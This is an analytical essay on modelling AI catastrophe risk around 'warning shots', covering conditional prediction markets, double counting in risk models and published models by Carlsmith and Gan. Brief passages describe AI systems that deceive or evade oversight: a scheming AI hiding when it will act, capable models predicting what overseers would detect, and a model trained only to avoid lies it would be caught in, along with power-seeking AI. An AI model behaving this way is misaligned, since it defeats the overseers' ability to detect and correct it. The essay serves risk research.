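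Scott Alexander proposed a method in *Mantic Monday* (2026) that doesn't require control of the event. His example is an election with a 25% chance that somebody strikes oil beforehand. The Democrats would raise GDP by three percentage points more than the Republicans whether or not that happens, but oil makes voters happier with the Republicans, who then win 90% of the time instead of 50%. Ordinary conditional prices would show the Democrats ahead by only 1.4 points, because oil is more likely to have been found if the Republicans win. Alexander would add a second set of markets, in which people bet on what the conditional prices will be the day before the election. By then everyone will know whether there is oil, so the gap will be three points in either case.

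The method works because the confounder becomes public before the election, but alignment difficulty doesn't become public before a warning shot. The day before a warning shot, traders would still be unsure whether alignment was hard, so the two conditional prices would still be 21 and 16.25 cents. Nobody would know that a warning shot was coming the next day, either. At best, the second set of markets could remove the influence of confounders that become public in time, such as a well-publicised jump in AI's abilities.

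Decisions about disclosure are more promising. Suppose traders know that a company has had an incident, but only the company has seen the details, and the public will respond only if the company publishes them. As before, publishing cuts the risk from 35% to 21%. Suppose also that the company prefers to hide bad news, so it publishes a third of its incidents if alignment is hard and two thirds if it is easy. Publication is then evidence that alignment is easy. The price would be 16.5 cents if the company publishes and 41 cents if it doesn't, a gap of 24.5 points instead of 14. If a die roll decided whether the company published, and bets counted only in that case, the prices would be 21 cents with publication and 35 cents without it.

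Hanson's remedy would let the company's staff trade. If they had found that alignment was hard, the price without publication would climb towards 50 cents, and outsiders would learn the bad news before the company had decided whether to release it. Real markets also tend to forbid insider trading. The crypto wallet Solflare, for example, lists AI contracts, including *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, that bar anyone with material non-public information from trading.

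A regulator could also randomise some responses, such as which AI projects get an extra audit after an incident, while traders bet on how many serious failures projects with and without the extra audit later have. But no legislature would decide at random whether to pass a licensing law, and few people would accept a random decision to keep a dangerous incident quiet.

For laws, traders could adapt Hanson's idea for elections, which is to count bets only if the vote is so close that the result is nearly a matter of chance. Dynomight cautions that a close result can have effects of its own. An AI law that passes by one vote might be easier to repeal than one with broad support, so the price could understate the effect of a popular law.

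### Betting on extinction

Another flaw in the running example's contract is that nobody could collect the $1 if humanity died out. A bet on extinction is therefore worth nothing to a trader who cares only about money, however likely extinction is. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a post by the creator of several Manifold markets on AI disasters, compares the prices of such markets to opinion polls.

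Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to solve this with a Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2030. The market ends and cancels before that date. According to *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, traders can buy early and sell at a profit if the price rises before the market ends, so they are betting on what other traders will come to believe, with no final outcome to correct them. At the time of the paper's comparison, Yudkowsky's market stood at 13%, while a similar one that waits for the outcome stood at 5%. The second market's incentive to bet against extinction may explain part of the gap, but Yudkowsky's market may also attract people who share his fears.

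Even betting on survival pays badly when the deadline is far away. If a contract on catastrophe by 2100 costs 21 cents, a bet on survival costs 79 cents and pays $1 in about 74 years. In a savings account at 4% interest, that 79 cents would grow to more than $14. A trader certain that humanity would survive would still have no reason to correct the price. Metaculus avoids this problem because it asks for forecasts without taking bets, but the conditional questions that the Forecasting Research Institute posted there had drawn little attention.

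Bets on outcomes that come sooner are much easier to settle. Traders could bet on whether Congress will require licences for advanced AI by the end of 2028 if a warning shot happens in 2027, and on whether it will if none happens. The organiser could then look up the answer and pay the winners.

The gap between those prices would be a better guide to the causal effect than a gap between catastrophe estimates, because legislators respond mainly to what they can see, not to how hard alignment really is. Public suspicion of AI could still distort the gap by leading to both more reported incidents and more laws. The gap also would not show how much a licensing law reduces the risk of catastrophe.

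### The markets that exist

Few existing markets come close to this. One on Manifold is conditional on an AI system being responsible for at least 5,000 American deaths by the end of 2027 (its creator updated the rules in January 2026), but traders bet on which company made the AI, not on what would happen next. In another user's market, described in Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, traders bet on how AI will kill everyone if it does, so nobody would be alive to collect any winnings.

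Two other markets cover separate parts of the question, but neither is conditional on a warning shot, so their prices don't measure a response to one. Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, which runs until January 2027, gave a 26% chance of restrictions on AI models above a certain size. It had 18 traders and a volume of 598 mana, the site's play money. Solflare's real-money contract, *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, put the chance of a pause before 2027 at 13%. The pages showing these figures are undated.

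With so few traders, prices may be inconsistent. At one point Manifold's markets put the chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029 at 56%, and the chance that it would kill at least 1,000 at 55%, though the second can't be less likely than the first. Alexander thinks the big betting companies neglect long-term and conditional questions because sport is more profitable. In January 2026, sport made up 81% of monthly volume on Kalshi, one of the two largest sites.

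The wording of the condition matters as much as the number of traders. In a discussion under Manifold's *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, one trader argued that some events did not qualify as warning shots, partly because they had not made other laboratories suddenly change course. If a market counts only events that prompt a response, traders cannot use it to estimate how likely a response is.

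## Combining the two effects in a risk model without cancelling or double counting

A risk model usually combines numbers from several sources, such as surveys, markets and other models. Each number may already include what a warning shot reveals, how people respond to it, or both. An analyst who loses track of this will count an effect twice or miss it altogether. In the running example, four catastrophe estimates differ only in what they include:

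| | Nobody responds | The response cuts the risk by 40% |
|---|---|---|
| View of alignment before the warning shot (40% "hard") | 23% | 13.8% |
| View of alignment after it (66.7% "hard") | 35% | 21% |

Moving down a column adds the evidence, which multiplies the risk by about 1.52. (The earlier figure of 2.15 compared worlds that have a warning shot with worlds that don't, where alignment is less likely to be hard.) Moving from left to right adds the response, which multiplies the risk by 0.6. The analyst can apply each factor only once.

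### Counting an effect twice

Suppose experts put the risk of catastrophe after a warning shot at 21%, taking everything into account, including how people would respond. An analyst believes the response would cut the risk by 40%. The 21% already includes that cut, since the experts would have given 35% if nobody responded. Multiplying 21% by 0.6 and reporting 12.6% would count the response twice.

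The same mistake can happen gradually. An expert who gave an estimate in October 2026 knew about the White House accord and had some expectation of how well the companies would keep to it. When the companies later hire auditors as promised, the analyst should lower that estimate only to the extent that the expert had doubted they would.

An analyst can just as easily count evidence twice. Suppose a model has already raised the probability of "hard" to 66.7% because of a warning shot, and so gives a risk of 21%. The analyst then reads that the experts' relative risk for warning shots is 1.17 (21% divided by the overall estimate of 17.96%) and multiplies the model's 21% by it, which gives about 24.6%. But the ratio should only be applied to an estimate that does not yet account for the warning shot. It also includes the response, so the analyst has counted both effects twice. Because the effects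 push in opposite directions, the error is under four percentage points and could easily go unnoticed.

Forecasters sometimes get the same evidence a second time through other people. Rosenberg and colleagues found that, for each group they studied, one highly informative question was whether the members' peers would change their minds about AI risk. They thought this was most likely because a change of mind among trusted people would point to surprising new information. If that information is a warning shot the forecaster already knows about, their colleagues' alarm adds little.

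### When the effects cancel

If the response cuts the risk by 53.6%, the estimate is 16.25% with or without a warning shot. An analyst who drops every variable that leaves the estimate unchanged would drop the warning shot from the model. The model would still give the right overall risk, as long as people kept responding the same way. But without a response, the risk after a warning shot would be 35% and the overall risk would be 23%. A government that concluded from the model that warning shots don't matter, and stopped preparing for them, could raise the overall risk by as much as 6.75 percentage points.

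Exact cancellation is unlikely, but for any cut between 45% and 60% the two estimates are within about three points of each other, a gap too small to detect in a survey of a few experts. Before removing the warning shot from the model, the analyst should therefore set the response to zero and check whether the estimate changes.

### Averaging answers to different questions

Suppose all the experts share the beliefs in the running example, but half give an all-things-considered forecast of 21% and half give an all-else-equal forecast of 13.8%. Their average is 17.4%, slightly below the overall estimate of about 18%. This makes it look as if warning shots make almost no difference, although every expert thinks they reveal a lot and prompt a useful response. The Forecasting Research Institute's split answers may mix the two kinds of forecast in this way.

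Averaging experts' conditional estimates can mislead even when they all interpret the question the same way. Suppose one expert gives a warning shot a 60% chance and estimates a 30% risk of catastrophe if it happens, while another gives it a 10% chance and estimates a 5% risk. The simple average of their conditional estimates is 17.5%. But if a warning shot happens, an analyst who had trusted the two equally should give the first expert six times as much weight as the second, because the first thought it six times as likely. The weighted estimate is 26.4%.

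Combining whole models requires the same care. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop with 22 experts and favour using several models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can weight each model by its past accuracy, but models of AI catastrophe have no such record. The analyst can at least check that the models all estimate the same quantity.

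Jackson and colleagues also expect different questions to need different models. A model for deciding whether the risk has crossed some limit may not be the best one for comparing ways to reduce it. For a warning shot, deciding whether the risk has crossed a limit requires only the 21%, but comparing ways to reduce it also requires the 35%.

### Building the model

The analyst can keep the effects apart by building a Bayesian network with separate nodes, or variables, for alignment difficulty, the warning shot, the response and catastrophe. As *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) explains, new evidence about one node spreads to the others through the links between them. When the analyst records that a warning shot has happened, the network raises the probability that alignment is hard, which in turn raises the risk of catastrophe. The analyst does not need to multiply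 by a relative risk afterwards.

A model of warning shots has to reason from an observed event back to alignment difficulty, which some networks cannot do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes a network that multiplies the chances that each stage of a cyberattack succeeds to get the overall chance of a successful attack. The paper notes that this network cannot give the chance of success at one stage given success at another.

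For every number in the model, the analyst should record the exact question the expert answered, the date of the answer, and whether the answer accounts for the evidence from a warning shot, the response to it, or both. If it accounts for a response, the analyst should also record which response the expert had in mind. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted a similar system for tracking the assumptions behind each parameter, so that whoever maintains a model can see which assumptions new information has overturned. They also generally preferred to update models when the evidence changes substantially, not only on fixed dates, so a warning shot would be an obvious time to update.

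When a warning shot happens, the analyst should first update the probability that alignment is hard, and then account for the response as it becomes visible. At first, the analyst has only a forecast of the response. The 40% cut in that forecast could, as before, be an average over a response that removes 90% of the risk, one that changes nothing and one that raises the risk by 25%. A year later, the analyst may know which response is happening, and the estimate would then move from 21% to 3.5%, 35% or about 44% respectively.

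In each case, the observed response replaces the expected one, and the calculation starts again from 35%. Reducing the 21% by 90%, to 2.1%, would count the response twice. If the response is itself evidence about alignment difficulty, the network also needs an arrow from alignment difficulty to the response.

The response to the warning shot needs the most testing, because very little is known about it and it greatly affects the estimate. Raising the warning shot's likelihood ratio from 2 to 4 raises the estimate from 18.4% to 22.6%. If the response cuts risk by 80% rather than not at all, the estimate falls from 35% to 7%.

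The analyst should also let the cut differ between hard and easy worlds:

| Cut in risk in hard worlds | Cut in risk in easy worlds | Estimate after a warning shot |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 21% |
| 40% | 20% | 21.3% |
| 20% | 60% | 27.3% |
| 60% | 20% | 14.7% |

About 95% of the risk after a warning shot comes from hard worlds, so cutting risk in easy worlds hardly matters. Jackson and colleagues point out that an error in a parameter matters less if the result barely responds to it. An analyst with limited access to experts should therefore mostly ask them how well a response would work if alignment is hard.

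### What a better response is worth

Suppose better preparation would let the response cut the risk by 50% instead of 40%. The risk after a warning shot would then be 17.5% instead of 21%, a difference of 3.5 percentage points. The chance of a warning shot is 36%, so before anyone knows whether one will happen, the preparation lowers the overall risk by 1.26 points, from about 18% to 16.7%.

An analyst who knew only the 21% figure might take a tenth off it and value the improvement at 2.1 percentage points instead of 3.5, while one who had dropped the warning shot from the model would value the improvement at zero.

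The model can also compare better preparation with better detection. If people noticed only half of all warning shots, and nobody responded to the others, the overall risk would be about 20.5%. Noticing all of them would lower it by 2.5 points, as much as adding 20 points to the cut in risk when every warning shot is noticed. Each improvement increases the value of the other. Adding ten points to the cut in risk would lower the overall risk by 1.26 points if every warning shot were noticed, but by only 0.63 points if half were.

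### Repeated warning shots

After one warning shot, the forecaster in the running example puts the probability that alignment is hard at 66.7%. A second warning shot that provided independent evidence of the same strength would raise this to 85.7%. But the two may share a cause, as the break-ins of 2026 did. Suppose that, once the first has happened, the second has an 80% chance of happening if alignment is hard and a 60% chance if it is easy. The second would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.33 and would raise the probability to 72.7%.

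Responses can overlap too. If the first warning shot led companies to hire outside auditors, the second cannot bring the same benefit again. An analyst who treated the two shots as entirely separate would apply the 40% cut twice, get a risk of 15.7%, and conclude that the second shot had lowered the risk from 21%. If the evidence overlaps as above and the second response adds nothing, the risk is 22.6%, so the second shot should have raised the estimate slightly.

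A second warning shot may also show that the response to the first was weaker than people had thought. If the forecaster therefore concludes that the response has cut the risk by only 20%, the estimate rises to about 30%.

The response to one warning shot can affect how likely the next one is, which in turn affects the next response. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) leaves such feedback loops to future network models. But as Jackson and colleagues note, a standard Bayesian network cannot contain a loop, and most current risk models describe a single moment.

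One solution is to give each year its own nodes for the warning shot and the response. The response in 2027 can then affect the chance of a warning shot in 2028, and every arrow points forward in time. Alignment difficulty can remain a single node that affects every year. The drawback is that experts have to supply many more probabilities.

Simpler models leave this feedback out. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) borrows a model from insurance in which disasters arrive at random with a constant average frequency. If that frequency is known, one disaster does not change the chance of another. The paper suggests that the model may suit a scheming AI, since such an AI would avoid giving people clues about when it will act.

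In practice, the analyst has to estimate the frequency by dividing the number of events by the number of years, so each event does provide some evidence. But this estimate doesn't depend on the order of events. Three warning shots in one year and one in the next average two a year, as do one followed by three, although the first pattern might suggest that a response is working and the second that things are getting worse. Carpenter and colleagues note that some versions of the model can include certain kinds of memory.

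A quiet period after developers respond to a warning shot is especially hard to interpret. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith expects fewer warning shots as AI systems become more capable, whether or not they are better aligned, because they will be better at predicting what people would detect and correct. Developers who penalise a model for lying could also end up teaching it only to avoid lies they would catch. If a real fix and a superficial one are equally likely to produce a quiet year, a quiet year is no evidence about which one the developers have found.

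### Forecasts that change the response

Publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose a government uses a published catastrophe estimate to decide how hard to work on AI safety after a warning shot, and that the risk would be 35% if the government did nothing.

| Published estimate | Cut in risk that follows | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 20% | 28% |
| 21% | 40% | 21% |
| 28% | 60% | 14% |

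If a forecaster publishes a catastrophe risk of 28%, the government is frightened into doing enough to cut the risk to 14%. If the forecaster then corrects the estimate to 14%, the government relaxes and the risk returns to 28%. Only an estimate of 21% is still accurate after the government has read it, and a forecaster could find that figure by working out how the government would react to each estimate.

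Sometimes no published estimate can be accurate, because the government's response to it changes the risk. Several proposals for governing AI would set a threshold of risk that triggers a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit. Suppose the risk is 35% without government action, and that action would cut it by 40%, to 21%. Suppose also that the government acts only if the published estimate is above 30%. Any estimate above 30% is then too high, because the government acts and the risk falls to 21%. Any estimate of 30% or less is too low, because the government does nothing and the risk stays at 35%.

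The forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing both conditional estimates, 35% if the government does nothing and 21% if it acts. The government's choice doesn't make either estimate wrong. The threshold should apply to the 35%, because a rule based on the risk with safeguards in place would remove them as soon as they brought the risk below the threshold.

*CENTRY* (2026), a method for monitoring AI systems, uses continually updated risk estimates to choose regulatory actions, which then influence how the monitored system behaves. A low estimate may therefore mean that the system is safe or that the current restrictions are working. Lifting the restrictions because of a low estimate might bring the risk back.

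Carpenter and colleagues treat this influence as a benefit of describing disasters in advance. They imagine a terrorist who uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it on New York subway cars. Officials who read the scenario can plan to monitor requests for dangerous molecules, check laboratories for the ingredients and warn passengers. Insurance specialists would estimate the losses from a successful attack, and estimating the losses with these measures in place would be a separate calculation.

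This separates the danger from the response to it. But Carpenter and colleagues define mitigation as something that reduces the expected loss, so that calculation excludes responses that increase it. A model of warning shots has to allow for such responses.

Such forecasts are also difficult to score. If the forecaster publishes only the 35%, and the government then responds well and no catastrophe follows, critics may say the forecaster exaggerated. The record should therefore include what the forecaster assumed about the government's response, so that people don't criticise the forecaster for a warning that worked.

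### Warning shots in published risk models

Carlsmith's essay breaks the risk from power-seeking AI into a chain of premises about the years up to 2070. It gives each premise a probability, conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI agents that plan and understand how to gain power | 65% |
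| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build agents that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the agents in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| All five | 5.4% |

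Carlsmith published these estimates in 2021, and by May 2022 had raised the overall estimate of existential catastrophe to more than 10%.

The chain has no separate step for a warning shot or a response, but both affect its probabilities. Carlsmith gives the fourth premise a 35% chance of being false partly because "a good number of warning shots" should come before such serious failures, and people may respond to them well. The 40% for the fifth premise also allows for the world responding effectively after that much damage. An analyst who cut the total by another 40% to account for responses to warning shots would count those responses twice.

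The evidence from a warning shot belongs mainly in the third premise, which is about alignment difficulty. Raising that premise from 40% to 66.7%, as in the running example, would raise the total from 5.4% to 9%. The fourth premise could stay at 65%, because Carlsmith already expected warning shots in worlds where the third premise is true. The fourth should change if the response to the warning shot turns out better or worse than Carlsmith expected.

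Carlsmith warns that people may not fully imagine a world where the earlier premises are true, and so may treat the premises as less closely related than they are. For example, someone who assumes that alignment is very hard might still give a response the same chance of success as in an ordinary world. Separate estimates for worlds where alignment is hard and worlds where it is easy would make this mistake easier to see.

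Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the risk over time. The model uses a hazard, which is the chance per month that catastrophe happens if it has not happened already:

hazard = (danger of having AI this capable + danger of each advance × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

In Gan's main scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The risk of catastrophe over that period is 75% at full speed, and about 40% if outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government limits it. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents them as a scenario, not as estimates of the real risk.

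This formula can represent a response to a warning shot as slower progress or added safety knowledge. It can't represent what the warning shot reveals about the danger, because Gan sets the level of danger in advance. But Gan also considers a case with a 25% risk at full speed, so an analyst could include the evidence by treating the 75% case as "hard" and the 25% case as "easy". With the probabilities in the running example, a warning shot would then raise the estimated risk from 45% to about 58%, before counting any response.

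An analyst who borrows a figure from such a model needs to check whether a "cut" refers to the hazard or to the probability. In Gan's scenario, the probability falls from 75% to 40%, which is a 47% cut in the probability but a 63% cut in the total hazard. In the running example, cutting the hazard in hard worlds by 40% would lower the probability of catastrophe there from 50% to 34%, whereas cutting the probability by 40% would lower it to 30%.

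Gan's results also show why a single figure for the response may be too simple. Suppose two rival countries agree to pause AI development. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly breaks the agreement could catch up faster and faster. In Gan's example, the countries have reason to keep cooperating for only about 19 months, or almost 32 if monitoring costs half as much. A response could therefore cut the risk substantially in its first year and much less in its third. And if a foreign rival keeps racing, some domestic safety rules lower the risk from the leading country's own AI but raise the risk for the world.

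In the race model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the harm from a disaster cancels out of each developer's decision, so fear of one does not slow developers down. But a warning shot can also reveal that alignment is hard, which lowers developers' estimates of the probability that a new system will be safe, and that probability does not cancel out. When the winner takes everything, a developer deploys its AI once the prize exceeds the investment cost divided by this probability. If a warning shot lowered both developers' estimates from 90% to 60%, the prize would have to be 50% larger before either deployed. They would still deploy too early for society as a whole, but later than without the warning shot.
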